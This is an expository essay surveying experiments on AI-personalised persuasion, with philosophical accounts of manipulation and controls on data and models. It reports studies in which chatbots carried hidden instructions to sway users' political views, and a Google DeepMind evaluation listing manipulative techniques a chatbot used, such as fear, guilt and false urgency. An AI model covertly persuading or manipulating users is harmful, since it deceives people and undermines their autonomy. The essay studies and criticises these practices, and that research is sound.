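*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts this result with large studies in which targeting added little to a strong general prompt. In the largest of the political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested ways AI developers might make a chatbot more persuasive. The experiment covered 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues (*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 2026). Extra training in persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Personalisation added less than one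 percentage point.

In all these experiments, participants read a message or had a conversation because the researchers asked them to. Velez and colleagues instead studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built the chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other participants used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

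Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, whereas the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point effect could be due to chance. One reason for the gap is that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to bring up the policy. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of users never encountered the policy, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app.

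The experiment does not isolate the effect of personalisation, because participants in every group could bring over their preferences from the AI they already used, and both persuasive chatbots argued against the person's own position. But it gives reason to expect that any gain found in a survey experiment will shrink in ordinary use, where people must first come across the message.

### Why some experiments find a gain and others do not

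Studies disagree partly because they compare personalised messages with different things. In Hackenburg and Margetts' averages, correctly targeted messages were 1.7 points better than wrongly targeted ones but 1.4 points worse than the general message. A researcher who ran only the first comparison could have reported that targeting worked. Comparisons with a human debater or a company's usual emails can mislead in the same way, because the personalised message may also be better written.

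How a sender matches messages to people also matters. Tappin and colleagues used data on how real people had responded to their messages, whereas GPT-4 had only a list of traits. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may lack accurate information about what narrow groups believe, or may write stereotyped messages that treat all Democrats as if they held the most common Democratic view. Peng and colleagues later found the same stereotyping in their twins. A third possibility is that the same argument for a policy works best for nearly everybody, in which case matching would add little, however good the model is.

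A message personalised for the wrong group can be less effective than a general one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested appeals for donations in two studies. Personalised appeals raised more than general ones in the second study but not in the first. The researchers think this is because the writers in the second study addressed their own demographic group, while those in the first had to write for several groups. Appeals aimed at the wrong group did worst in both studies, perhaps because readers who see that a message is meant for someone else find it less relevant than one meant for everybody.

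*Customer Prototypicality and the Effectiveness of Segment-Level Personalization* (Iyengar, Park and Sisodia, 2026) describes a field experiment with a retailer that sorted customers into three groups by value, using numerical profiles of their behaviour. The researchers randomly varied whether a message said its recommendations were "for you", and whether the recommendations came from the retailer's algorithm or a list of bestsellers. Among high-value customers, combining "for you" with the algorithm's recommendations increased the response of those who were typical of the group but put off those at its edge.

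Iyengar and colleagues argue that the phrase makes people expect a good match, so a bad one disappoints them more. If so, two retailers could use the same method and get opposite results because one has more typical customers. The average effect across both kinds of customer could also be close to zero even though the message changed the behaviour of each.

The apparent effect of a message also depends on which outcome researchers measure. *Sensed but Not Told* describes experiments that varied the personality and emotional language of a chatbot that asked for charitable donations. Users' trust and empathy changed, but their donations did not change consistently.

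### Headlines that learn from clicks

If matching works because of data on real reactions, models trained on such data should do better than models that aren't. Jung and An (2026) tested this in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, using headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. Between 2013 and 2015, Upworthy randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. Jung and An trained a language model on tests from before October 2014 and had it predict the winners of later ones.

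When Jung and An asked the small model Qwen3-8B which of two headlines it would click, it picked the winner 53.7% of the time. After training on clicks, it did so 86.5% of the time. The much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.1% without such training, and a simple classifier based on word counts scored 69.4%.

In one test, 1.20% of people who saw the headline "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" clicked on it, compared with 0.27% for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Both untrained models picked the second headline, while the trained one correctly picked the first. The untrained Qwen also tended to pick headlines phrased as questions, even though questions reduced clicks.

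The 86.5% applies to clear cases, because the researchers tested only pairs of headlines with a statistically significant difference in clicks. Choosing the best headline from a full set, about four on average, was harder, and the trained model succeeded 46% of the time.

None of this is a gain from personalisation, because Upworthy's data contain no information about individual readers. The model learned which headlines attract more clicks from the audience as a whole. On another dataset that included readers' histories, training a model on clicks worked no better than giving the reader's history to a model without that training. Every model that used only text performed close to chance at predicting watch time on short videos.

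The result means that a publisher or advertiser with records of past tests can improve its messages considerably without any personal data. The superhero headline brought 93 more clicks per 10,000 views than its rival. A health agency could train a model on its own tests in the same way, but it would have to choose the objective carefully, because a headline that attracts clicks to an article on vaccines may still discourage vaccination.

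### Eleven months of automated marketing

Clicks are also a poor guide to sales, as a long experiment with a delivery app shows. *Sustained Impact of Agentic Personalisation in Marketing* (Jeunen, Hanna and Wheeler, 2026) followed about 8.8 million people who had stopped using the app for a while. An automated system sent messages to a random 90% of them, and the other 10% received the company's usual messages.

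Marketers supplied the parts of a message, such as greetings, offers and tones of voice. The system combined these parts for each user and set the timing, frequency and channel. It learned from what users did next, much as Kaptein's persuasion profiles could, using random draws to balance trying new combinations against reusing successful ones. The marketers kept adding and refining parts for four months, then let the system run without their changes for seven months.

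| Days on which a user did this | Change in the first four months | Change in the next seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the app from a notification | +65.3% | +57% |
| Used the app in any positive way | +2.8% | +2.4% |
| Made a purchase or similar conversion | +0.3% (±0.24) | +0.2% (±0.27) |

All changes are relative to the usual messages. The system was very good at getting people to tap on notifications, but it had little effect on purchases. Many of those who tapped would probably have opened the app anyway. In the first phase, the system added about three days with a purchase for every 1,000 there would have been otherwise, and the effect in the second phase could be zero. Purchases in one category that mattered to the business rose more, by 1.2%.

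Even the 0.3% gain does not come from personalisation alone, because the system could also choose better times than the usual rules or send messages more often, and the marketers may have supplied better wording. All three authors work for Aampe, which makes the system, but they reported the 0.3% gain alongside one of 65%, which is some evidence of candour.

Other commercial experiments also do not isolate the gain from personalisation. Researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2025) worked with an Indian online retailer of eco-friendly products, which sent customers advertisements through WhatsApp. They report that personalised videos made with generative AI drew more clicks than less sophisticated content, but wonder how long this will last. People may watch a video that addresses them personally because they have never seen one before.

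*SPAR* (2026) describes an AI sales agent that contacted merchants on the Chinese wholesale site 1688 over several sessions and improved its strategies from experience. In a live test with more than 30,000 merchants in each group, conversions were 15.8% higher than with an agent that relied on a simple prompt, and the agent needed 9.2% fewer sessions. Removing either of its two learning processes reduced the gain to 12.6% or 10.1%. The effect on sales is large, but both agents could adapt to what a merchant said, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation. Most of the advantage could come from strategies that work on merchants in general.

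### Text messages about heart medication

Health researchers have had the same difficulty turning attention into behaviour. A trial published in *JAMA* in 2025 tested text messages for patients with chronic heart and circulation problems in three American health systems, using pharmacy records to identify when patients were late collecting a refill. One group received a plain reminder, a second received a reminder that used techniques from behavioural science, a third also received messages from a chatbot, and a fourth received usual care.

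The researchers measured the share of days on which each patient had medicine available. *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, their summary of the trial, reports that the messages did not improve this over 12 months. The three message groups finished between 62% and 63%, compared with about 61% for usual care. The plain reminder did about as well as the more elaborate versions, so there is no sign that better wording helped.

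After three months, adherence was 5% higher in the message groups, and the typical gap between refills was five days shorter. The researchers ran this analysis only after seeing the data, so the result is weaker evidence. Patients may have paid attention to the texts at first and later ignored them. The researchers do not know how many patients read the messages, and the pharmacy records may have missed some refills.

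The trial used personal data to decide when to message patients, and did not use a predictive model to choose the wording for each one. Such a model might have done better, but there are obstacles that no wording can remove. Patients mostly asked the pharmacists about the cost of refills and how to get them. A text message cannot make a medicine cheaper, although a pharmacy that learned from a patient's data that cost was a problem could offer a discount.

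The heart trial and the delivery app had very different aims, but their results look similar. Both senders found it hard to change the final behaviour, which was taking medicine for a year in the trial and placing an order in the app. A company that reports a 65% rise in notification clicks and a hospital that reports no change in adherence may have equally effective messages.

### Whether small gains are harmless

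The gains in most of these experiments are small. A person whose chance of acting changes by a tenth of a percentage point has hardly lost control of her choices, so one could argue that such small gains do little harm. However, a sender can reach millions of people and write to them repeatedly.

This example uses invented numbers to compare the effect of a single advertisement with the added effect of personalisation. Suppose a tobacco company reaches one million people who have recently quit smoking. Its best single advertisement raises each person's chance of relapse by 0.5 percentage points, and choosing the advertisement for each person adds another 0.1 points. The single advertisement would cause 5,000 relapses, and personalisation would cause 1,000 more.

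Across a million people, the difference between 0.5 and 0.6 points is 1,000 people who start smoking again and would not otherwise have done so. Each of them relapses fully, even though nobody can identify them. The argument from small gains is correct only in that no individual would notice the difference.

Repetition can multiply this number, depending on how quickly people stop responding. If each message has a fraction *r* of the effect of the one before, then *k* messages to *N* people, with a first gain of *g*, produce about

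extra relapses = *N* × *g* × (1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*<sup>*k*−1</sup>)

With 12 monthly messages and no fading (*r* = 1), the personalisation gain causes just under 12,000 relapses. If the effect halves with each message (*r* = 0.5), it causes about 2,000, almost all from the first few messages.

The evidence suggests that the effects of personalised messages fade over time. *Repeated marketing tests reveal why customers respond differently to offers* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a working paper by Peter Ebbes, Eva Ascarza and Oded Netzer on repeated experiments at a telecoms provider in the Middle East. The provider's customers became less responsive as the promotions continued. In the delivery app, the system's advantage grew while marketers were adding new material, levelled off after they stopped, and declined towards the end.

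Velez and colleagues also found no clear growth from week to week in the effect of hidden political persuasion by a chatbot. Before the experiment, they used each person's earlier conversations to estimate how often the chatbot would find an opening to persuade them. The third of users with the most expected openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their views did not change more.

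Repetition also hurts the sender. Users of the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to think it was biased and trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that tries harder to persuade may lose its audience, though an advertiser that pays to appear on someone else's platform has less to lose than the platform.

The fading of a message's effect offers less protection when the sender can choose the moment, because a short-lived effect is enough to sell a packet of cigarettes to someone with a craving or to keep a voter at home on election day. Among Velez and colleagues' participants who had an opening for a persuasive conversation in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect was 0.099 standard deviations, about three times the overall figure. These participants were self-selected, so the difference may not be causal, but it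 is consistent with an effect that is strongest within a day.

Averages can also hide harm to particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* notes that studies of social media often find no average effect and pay little attention to the groups that campaigns target. It cites a large field experiment in which a social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but did affect it in particular groups. Likewise, an advertisement that has no effect on most of the million people could still cause many relapses among those who quit last week.

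In the tobacco example, though, a ban on personalisation would prevent only 1,000 of the 6,000 relapses caused by the first advertisement, because the other 5,000 come from the message that everyone receives.

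## When choosing the most effective message becomes manipulation

The number of people a message sways does not show whether it manipulates them. A truthful advertisement for nicotine patches can change thousands of decisions without manipulating anyone, and a lie that nobody believes is still an attempt to manipulate. Philosophers usually contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons to weigh, and with coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about which other kinds of influence count as manipulation.

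### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, which a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A manipulator usually exploits a weakness, such as a bias or a low mood, and is more dangerous when targeting one person's particular weakness, but influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation. In their view, the deeper harm is to the person's autonomy, her ability to act for reasons she recognises as her own, which manipulation can damage even if she loses no money.

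A message is manipulative if the person receiving it couldn't work out roughly who is trying to influence her, and how. She doesn't need to understand the psychology. A graphic picture on a cigarette packet works partly through disgust, but most smokers can guess that a health authority put it there to discourage them. They would rightly feel manipulated if they later learned that the alcohol industry had paid for the same pictures, hoping that people would drink instead of smoke.

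Good intentions make no difference to this test. If your friends know that you want to drink less and secretly arrange for you to see articles about the calories in alcohol, they have manipulated you even if you are glad about the result.

The test does badly with pressure that everyone can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that guilt trips and nagging are obvious, yet most people call them manipulative. A harder case is an employee who openly tempts a recovering alcoholic colleague to drink, to beat him to a promotion. Defenders of the hidden-influence account reply that if the colleague cannot resist, the employee has coerced him, and if he can, he has acted on a bad reason of his own. Many people will find that reply hard to accept. A cigarette company that openly tempts someone who has just quit is doing much the same thing as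 the employee.

### Influence that bypasses or corrupts reasoning

Other accounts start from the idea that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. Taken literally, this applies to almost no cases. Subliminal advertising would qualify if it worked as people imagine, but a guilt trip would not, because its target still thinks about what to do.

A looser definition of manipulation covers any influence that is not rational, which is too broad. A smoker may learn nothing new from a vivid picture of a diseased lung, yet the picture is not obviously manipulative. The definition would also cover someone who dresses up for a job interview to make an impression that one day's clothes can hardly justify.

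A more useful test is whether the sender is trying to make the person's reasoning worse. In 1996 the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions, and that manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short of those ideals. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it is focused on something that matters little to the decision. By this test, a warning can frighten smokers without manipulating them, provided that the danger justifies the fear.

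Nagging is a problem for this account too. If an app texts a smoker every ten minutes until she puts out her cigarette, she may give in without acquiring any false belief or misplaced emotion. Some philosophers therefore define manipulation as either trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common. Noggle has more recently argued that both cause mistakes. Trickery gives a person a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure makes her act against her better judgement. Others doubt that manipulative pressure always works that way.

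### Nudges that keep adjusting

*'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) examines systems that steer people continuously. A *nudge*, such as putting fruit in front of the chocolate cake, arranges choices in a way that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or significantly changing the costs. In a *hypernudge*, software keeps rearranging the choices in response to what the person does and to trends in the wider population. The designer also receives the data and can reuse it for other purposes.

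Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. The hump slows every vehicle, including ambulances, and has no effect once the driver has passed. If a driver ignores a direction from Google Maps, the software gives her a new route based on her position and the traffic. Yeung objects to commercial hypernudges because they can exploit irrational habits, users cannot see how they work, and one company can steer millions of people at once. Her test is whether people have specifically agreed to the deceptive part of the technique, and she does not count accepting a privacy policy as agreement.

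Continual adjustment alone is a poor test of manipulation. Google Maps, for example, is personal, persistent and hard to understand, but it takes drivers where they asked to go.

Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, adds that a hypernudge is a system of nudges that changes over time in response to feedback, so personalisation alone is not enough. For example, some American students received text messages about their financial aid applications that varied with how much of the form they had completed. Mills considers these ordinary nudges because a simple program sent them at fixed intervals. By this definition, a quitting app that learns from each of Ana's cravings is a hypernudge, but a single advertisement matched to her personality is not.

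Mills sees the effort of refusing as the main burden. If someone declines to become an organ donor when she passes her driving test, no official follows up with a smaller request, such as donating only her kidneys. With a hypernudge, the prompts continue after she refuses, and often she can escape them only by giving up the service.

### Four messages to a smoker

The table separates the sender's aim from the means. All four messages go to Ana, who smokes and would like to stop.

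| | Accurate message | Exploited weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Health | A clinic tells Ana her true risk of heart disease if she keeps smoking | A clinic's model predicts that Ana is easily frightened, so the clinic tells her that her next cigarette could kill her |
| Sale | A pharmacy advertises the true price of nicotine patches and how often they work | A cigarette company sends Ana a genuine discount at the moment its model predicts a craving |

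The accurate warning passes every test, as long as Ana knows who sent it and why. Yeung's concern would apply only if the clinic kept rewording and resending the warning until she gave in.

The exaggerated warning gives Ana a false belief and more fear than the facts justify, so it corrupts her reasoning. The influence is also hidden, since she does not know that the clinic overstated the danger or that it chose her for this message because she frightens easily. The clinic will have manipulated her even if she quits and becomes healthier.

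Few philosophers think manipulation is wrong in every case, so the benefit might justify it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. On a common view, saving lives outweighs the wrong, but the interrogator should still use an honest method if one would work. The clinic faces no such emergency and could use an honest warning, so its good aim is a weak excuse for manipulation.

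The pharmacy's advertisement passes the tests, as the accurate warning does. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith compared advertising to demons that fill people with passions for silk shirts and chamber pots, while the philosopher Robert Arrington argued that it very rarely manipulates anyone. Both sides can accept that accurate information is the least suspect kind of advertising, although a seller can still mislead by choosing which facts to give. A truthful advertisement for cheaper cigarettes need not be manipulative, but it may still do great harm, so the case for restricting it does not depend on proving manipulation.

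The discount on cigarettes is the most difficult of the four. Every word is true, and Ana can see that it is an advertisement, but she cannot see why it arrived at that moment. That makes it manipulative under the hidden-influence test. If the company announced that it times its offers to cravings, the discount would pass that test, but the craving would be just as strong. Noggle's later account handles this better, since Ana makes a mistake if she buys cigarettes against her own judgement, whether or not she knows about the timing.

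Timing a message to a craving can help a smoker rather than exploit her. Thrul and colleagues also predict where people will want to smoke, and the app in their trial sends them help when they arrive. The app supports a decision that the smoker made when she was calm, whereas the cigarette company uses her craving to undo it.

### Weaknesses that nobody has named

A salesperson has to notice a customer's loneliness to exploit it, but a company using a behavioural model needs only a pattern in the data. Yeung points out that hypernudges rely on correlations that people could not find unaided. Suppose a model predicts that Ana is more likely to buy cigarettes on evenings when she has phoned her mother, and the company's software starts sending her offers then. Ana may never have noticed the pattern, and the company may see only a higher score, without knowing whether the cause is sadness, relief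 or a habit of smoking while she talks.

If nobody knows why a message works, it is hard to tell whether it gives Ana a reason or exploits a weakness. This is a problem for accounts of manipulation that depend on the sender's intentions. Under Noggle's 1996 definition, a manipulator tries to cause what he himself regards as a fault in someone's state of mind. The company in this example has no opinion about Ana's state of mind and uses whatever message sells.

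The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses software that tries out different content and keeps whatever increases purchases or votes. One could say that manipulation needs no intention, that software cannot manipulate, or that it manipulates only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk's answer fits individual behavioural models best. He holds that people manipulate when they influence someone without caring whether their method shows that person reasons to act. On this view, a company that maximises sales without asking why its messages work manipulates through carelessness, and so does a clinic that maximises quitline calls in the same way.

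Klenk's account also covers the deceptive wording that write-and-score loops can produce without anyone intending it. It therefore requires senders to check what the system has learned, as well as to have honest intentions. The account may be too broad, however. A doctor who hurriedly repeats a slogan from a leaflet has not thought about whether it gives the patient a reason either, and calling that manipulation seems harsh.

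A researcher can also write a weakness into a model directly. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, describe biased reasoning with equations. One of them, for a claim that is either true or false, amounts to:

new odds = (old odds)<sup>α</sup> × (strength of evidence)<sup>β</sup>

The strength of evidence is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A perfect reasoner gives a weight of 1 to both prior knowledge (α) and new evidence (β). Someone with α below 1 gives too little weight to what she knew before, and someone with β above 1 gives too much weight to new evidence.

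Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that a new cigarette is safer than her usual one, or odds of 0.25. If she then hears evidence of strength 3, a perfect reasoner's odds would rise to 0.75, or a 43% chance. If Ana's α is 0.5, her odds rise to 1.5, or 60%. A seller who knew her α could expect new evidence to move her further than it should, even if everything the seller told her was true.

Cheng and colleagues built persuasion games from old London criminal trials, in which a prosecutor tries to convince a court. Small language models that were trained on listeners with various biases changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on perfect reasoners. All the listeners were simulated, so it is unknown whether the training would help models persuade real people.

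Current models predict individual responses poorly, so finding a private weakness in a real person is probably still rare. Using a smoker's location and past smoking to predict when she will want a cigarette may be much easier, and a seller could exploit that prediction without understanding anything else about her.

### Google DeepMind's experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported nine studies that tested whether the company's Gemini 3 Pro model can manipulate people (*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Of the 10,101 participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India.

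The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, then discussed the subject with a chatbot for at least five exchanges. The chatbot had a hidden goal in each conversation, such as winning support for a policy. One version was instructed to use particular manipulative techniques. The other had the same kind of goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

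Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it:

- In the policy studies, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus (worth $3 in the United States) to a campaign group.
- In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary $1,000 or its equivalent between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small real bonus on their choice.
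- In the health studies, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. They could ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial supply.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so afterwards. The table compares the two chatbots with the cards. "Instructed" refers to the chatbot instructed to manipulate.

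| | Existing view became stronger | View switched sides | Signed petition or asked for advice | Gave up or staked money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chatbots did better | Both did better | Both did better | No clear difference |
| Finance | Both did better, instructed most | Both did better | No clear difference | Both did better |
| Health | Uninstructed did worse | Only instructed did better | No clear difference | No clear difference |

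The chatbots had the most influence in finance and the least in health. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health may have made it repetitive, and participants did rate it as less knowledgeable and engaging on that topic. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. The chatbots' weaker influence in health is therefore weak evidence that people resist manipulation about their health. The task also resembled choosing a product in a shop more than reading a public health warning.

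Results differed between countries on every measure in every domain. India differed most, in 22 of 24 comparisons with the United Kingdom or the United States. Indian participants were more likely to commit to acting on health and policy, although their existing views strengthened less often. A company that tested a chatbot only on Americans could misjudge its effects elsewhere.

The researchers also measured how often the chatbot used manipulative techniques, which they call its *propensity*, separately from whether it changed people's views or actions, its *efficacy*. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques:

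- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- hostility towards other groups
- making people doubt their surroundings
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The instructed chatbot used at least one technique in 30.3% of its replies, compared with 8.8% for the other chatbot. In the policy studies, however, the instructed chatbot was not significantly more effective on any measure.

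Some techniques may have backfired. People who received appeals to fear or guilt were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position, while people tended to move more when it encouraged hostility towards other groups or doubts about their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the chatbot might, for example, have appealed to fear mostly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of correlations they tested.

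Akbulut and colleagues argue that a manipulative attempt does harm even if it fails, because it disrespects the person's ability to reason. The EU's AI Act, however, bans manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The experiments support measuring both the attempts and their effects, because counting manipulative phrases tells a regulator little about whether they worked, and people may also change their minds in response to good arguments.

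The comparison with the cards does not isolate the effect of manipulation, because a conversation can also persuade by answering questions. Comparing the two chatbots is more informative, but even the uninstructed one had a hidden goal. A chatbot that openly stated its goal and argued honestly would have been a useful third version. The studies also did not test messages tailored to a person's weaknesses or focus on vulnerable people, such as people who have just stopped smoking. The small benefit from manipulative techniques in general therefore gives little reassurance about an offer timed to Ana's craving.

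### Whether health nudges are manipulative

Defenders of personalised health messages can argue that every message has a framing. A surgeon can describe an operation as having a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and even a surgeon who gives both figures must put one first. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to agree to an operation when they hear the survival rate. If framing is unavoidable, it may seem pointless to object when a clinic picks the framing that works best.

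The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who is riding a crowded subway train to a job interview and cannot avoid bumping into people. He takes the opportunity to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse bumping the rival off the train.

The story shows that the clinic needs a better defence of its choice, but not that the choice is wrong. Jones's rival did not want to leave the train, whereas a smoker may want help to quit. Defenders of health nudges can therefore appeal to the smoker's consent, to openness about the method, or to the smoker's interests.

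Consent is strongest when a person asks to be influenced, for example by installing an app to help her quit smoking. Accepting a privacy policy is weak consent. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every policy one accepts would take 244 hours a year, and many uses of the data are devised only after people agree. Facebook said its terms of service covered an experiment in which it altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 users to see whether emotions spread, though those users could hardly have expected it. Even real consent has limits, since a smoker who agrees to reminders has not agreed to be lied to about her next cigarette.

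Disclosure lets people decide whether to accept an influence. Yeung imagines a sign at a cafeteria entrance explaining that the manager has displayed the healthier dishes more prominently to help customers choose them. The sign may remove the manipulation, but Yeung expects it would also weaken the nudge. Mills disagrees, citing several experiments in which nudges still worked after people learned about them. As of 2022, he knew of no such test on hypernudges.

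A useful check on a message is to imagine telling the recipient why it was chosen, even if nobody ever does. A clinic could comfortably tell Ana, "We chose this advice because you found similar advice helpful." But it could not expect a warning to work after telling her, "We exaggerated the danger because you frighten easily." This check is not enough for the cigarette offer, which could still work after a full explanation because Ana would still have the craving.

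The appeal to a person's interests is the most tempting for health workers and needs the most care. Quitting benefits almost every smoker, but a message that encourages it can still be dishonest. It also matters who decides what a smoker's interests are. An app that supports Ana's own plan to quit is easier to justify than a campaign aimed at someone who knows the risks and has chosen to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that worries about manipulation can themselves become a reason to override people's choices, especially those of people with less power, when experts assume that nobody would freely choose what the experts consider irrational.

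Manipulating people for their own good can also deprive health services of information they need. Dunn and colleagues warn that people who discover that organisations are monitoring and steering them may start hiding what they do, and cite Twitter users who switched to coded language when the platform acted against hate speech. Many people post openly about their use of painkillers, stimulants and alcohol. If they stopped, clinics would find it harder to identify who needed help.

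## Controls on data, models and their users

Someone who obtains a clinic's model may not share the clinic's intentions. The clinic can set limits when it collects the data, when it releases the data or the model, when people query the model, and when someone acts on its predictions. The clinic has full control during collection but can only guess at later uses. Once someone acts on the predictions, the use is clear, but another organisation may control it.

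### Consent and withdrawal

Researchers can start by telling participants which uses they will allow. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) report working on consent with their university's ethics board for over six months for their study of interview agents, now titled *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They limited the agents to academic use and warned participants that complete anonymity was hard to achieve and that future models might infer more from an interview than current ones could.

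Consent of this kind gives Stanford a clear reason to refuse a marketer, but it does not bind a company that conducts its own interviews and asks for broader permission. Narrow consent also blocks good uses that nobody foresaw. A team that collected ratings for a quit-smoking app might have to ask its participants again before studying vaping, and some would not reply. When the Stanford study paid people a further $30 to return after two weeks, 72% of first-round participants completed the second round.

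Consent gives participants little protection if the data is released on broader terms than they agreed to. Qadri and colleagues told participants who rated health posters that their answers would help build a simulator for public health training and practice. The terms of the published dataset, PHORECAST, allow education, research and the development of AI models in general. Answers that people gave to help future health workers could therefore be used to train an advertising model.

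Participants can also ask for their data to be removed later. Park and colleagues promise to honour such requests for 25 years, as far as they can. Qadri and colleagues aim to remove a person's entries within 30 days of verifying their identity. Finding the right entries may be hard, because they deliberately stored contact details separately from the answers. Removal also doesn't delete any copies that others have already downloaded.

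An interview agent is easier to withdraw if the transcript has never left the university, because deleting the transcript then ends the agent. But withdrawal hardly affects a response function that learned from many people. When researchers trained models on SocSci210, the collection of academic experiments, accuracy levelled off at about 10% of the participants. Removing a thousand people from a dataset of 400,000 would therefore probably not noticeably change a model's accuracy.

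### Group answers and individual answers

Park and colleagues decided not to publish the interviews, apart from a sample to show the format. They planned to keep the rest on a server and let academics send questions to the agents. This plan left open which questions users could ask, whether they would see individual agents' answers or only totals, and who could apply for access.

The plan has two tiers of access. Academics who sign a usage agreement can get totals for any group of agents on fixed tasks, such as the study's own surveys. Those who want to ask their own questions and see each agent's answers must explain the purpose of the research and its potential harms to participants, then wait for approval. The table adds the two combinations that Stanford did not choose.

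| | Totals for a group | Each agent's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | Open tier: shows what groups think, but cannot test a new message | Shows one person's likely views, but cannot test a new message |
| The user's own questions | Can rank new advertisements by average effect | Restricted tier: can also look for the best message for each kind of person |

Limiting users to fixed questions does more to prevent repurposing than showing them only totals. A seller who could submit advertisements could quickly compare them using only group averages, and a propagandist could rank anti-vaccine posts in the same way. Totals mainly protect the participants, because a user who could ask open questions and see individual answers might work out who a participant is. In the worst case that Park and colleagues describe, someone could manipulate an agent's answers to attribute harmful or defamatory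 statements to the real person.

The team also logs how people use each agent, and participants can see what their own agents are doing, according to *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Joon Sung Park compares an agent to a person's genomic data and thinks the agent should belong to that person.

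The open tier is of limited use to health researchers. They cannot test a new warning until the team has reviewed it and added it to the list, and they cannot use totals to simulate how one smoker's decision to quit influences her friends. Requiring every user to get approval from an ethics board would protect participants better, but it would slow down machine-learning researchers, whose field does not usually require such approval.

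### Whether a marketer may use the open material

Park and colleagues withheld the interviews but released the software that turns a transcript into an agent under an open-source licence. Such licences allow commercial use, so a marketer who pays for new interviews can build agents the same way.

Anyone can download PHORECAST without applying for a licence. Its terms forbid users from identifying the participants, but they do not exclude companies, and developing an AI model is a permitted purpose. A marketer could reasonably argue that this covers training a model on reactions to health posters to predict reactions to advertisements. The terms mention only developing and evaluating models, so it is less clear whether the marketer could then use the model in a campaign.

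Han and colleagues link to their analysis code and message data, but their paper does not state terms for reuse. A company would have to look for a licence at each link, because public access does not by itself give permission for commercial use. The same goes for SocSci210 and Twin-2K-500, which are also public.

The licences of the underlying language models rarely prevent commercial use. Alibaba released Qwen2.5-14B, the basis of one of the SocSci210 models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows it. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, which Qadri and colleagues fine-tuned, also allows commercial use for all but the largest companies, subject to a list of prohibited uses.

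A stricter licence that banned commercial use would exclude tobacco companies, but also start-ups with apps that help people quit smoking. A licence could instead prohibit particular uses, such as promoting tobacco. The data's owner would struggle to detect a breach, though, because a finished advertisement shows no trace of the data used to make it.

### What privacy techniques leave untouched

Removing names does little to hide the identity of someone who gives a long interview. Park and colleagues replaced participants' names with pseudonyms. One excerpt in their paper also omits the person's age and place of origin, but it still describes a series of jobs that few other people can have had.

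*Differential privacy* gives a mathematical guarantee. It adds random noise to a calculation so that the result hardly depends on any one person's record. If *D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's record, then for every set of possible results *S*,

P[*M*(*D*) is in *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P[*M*(*D*′) is in *S*]

Here *M* is the calculation, including its noise, and a smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 1, changing Ana's record can make any result at most about 2.7 times as likely.

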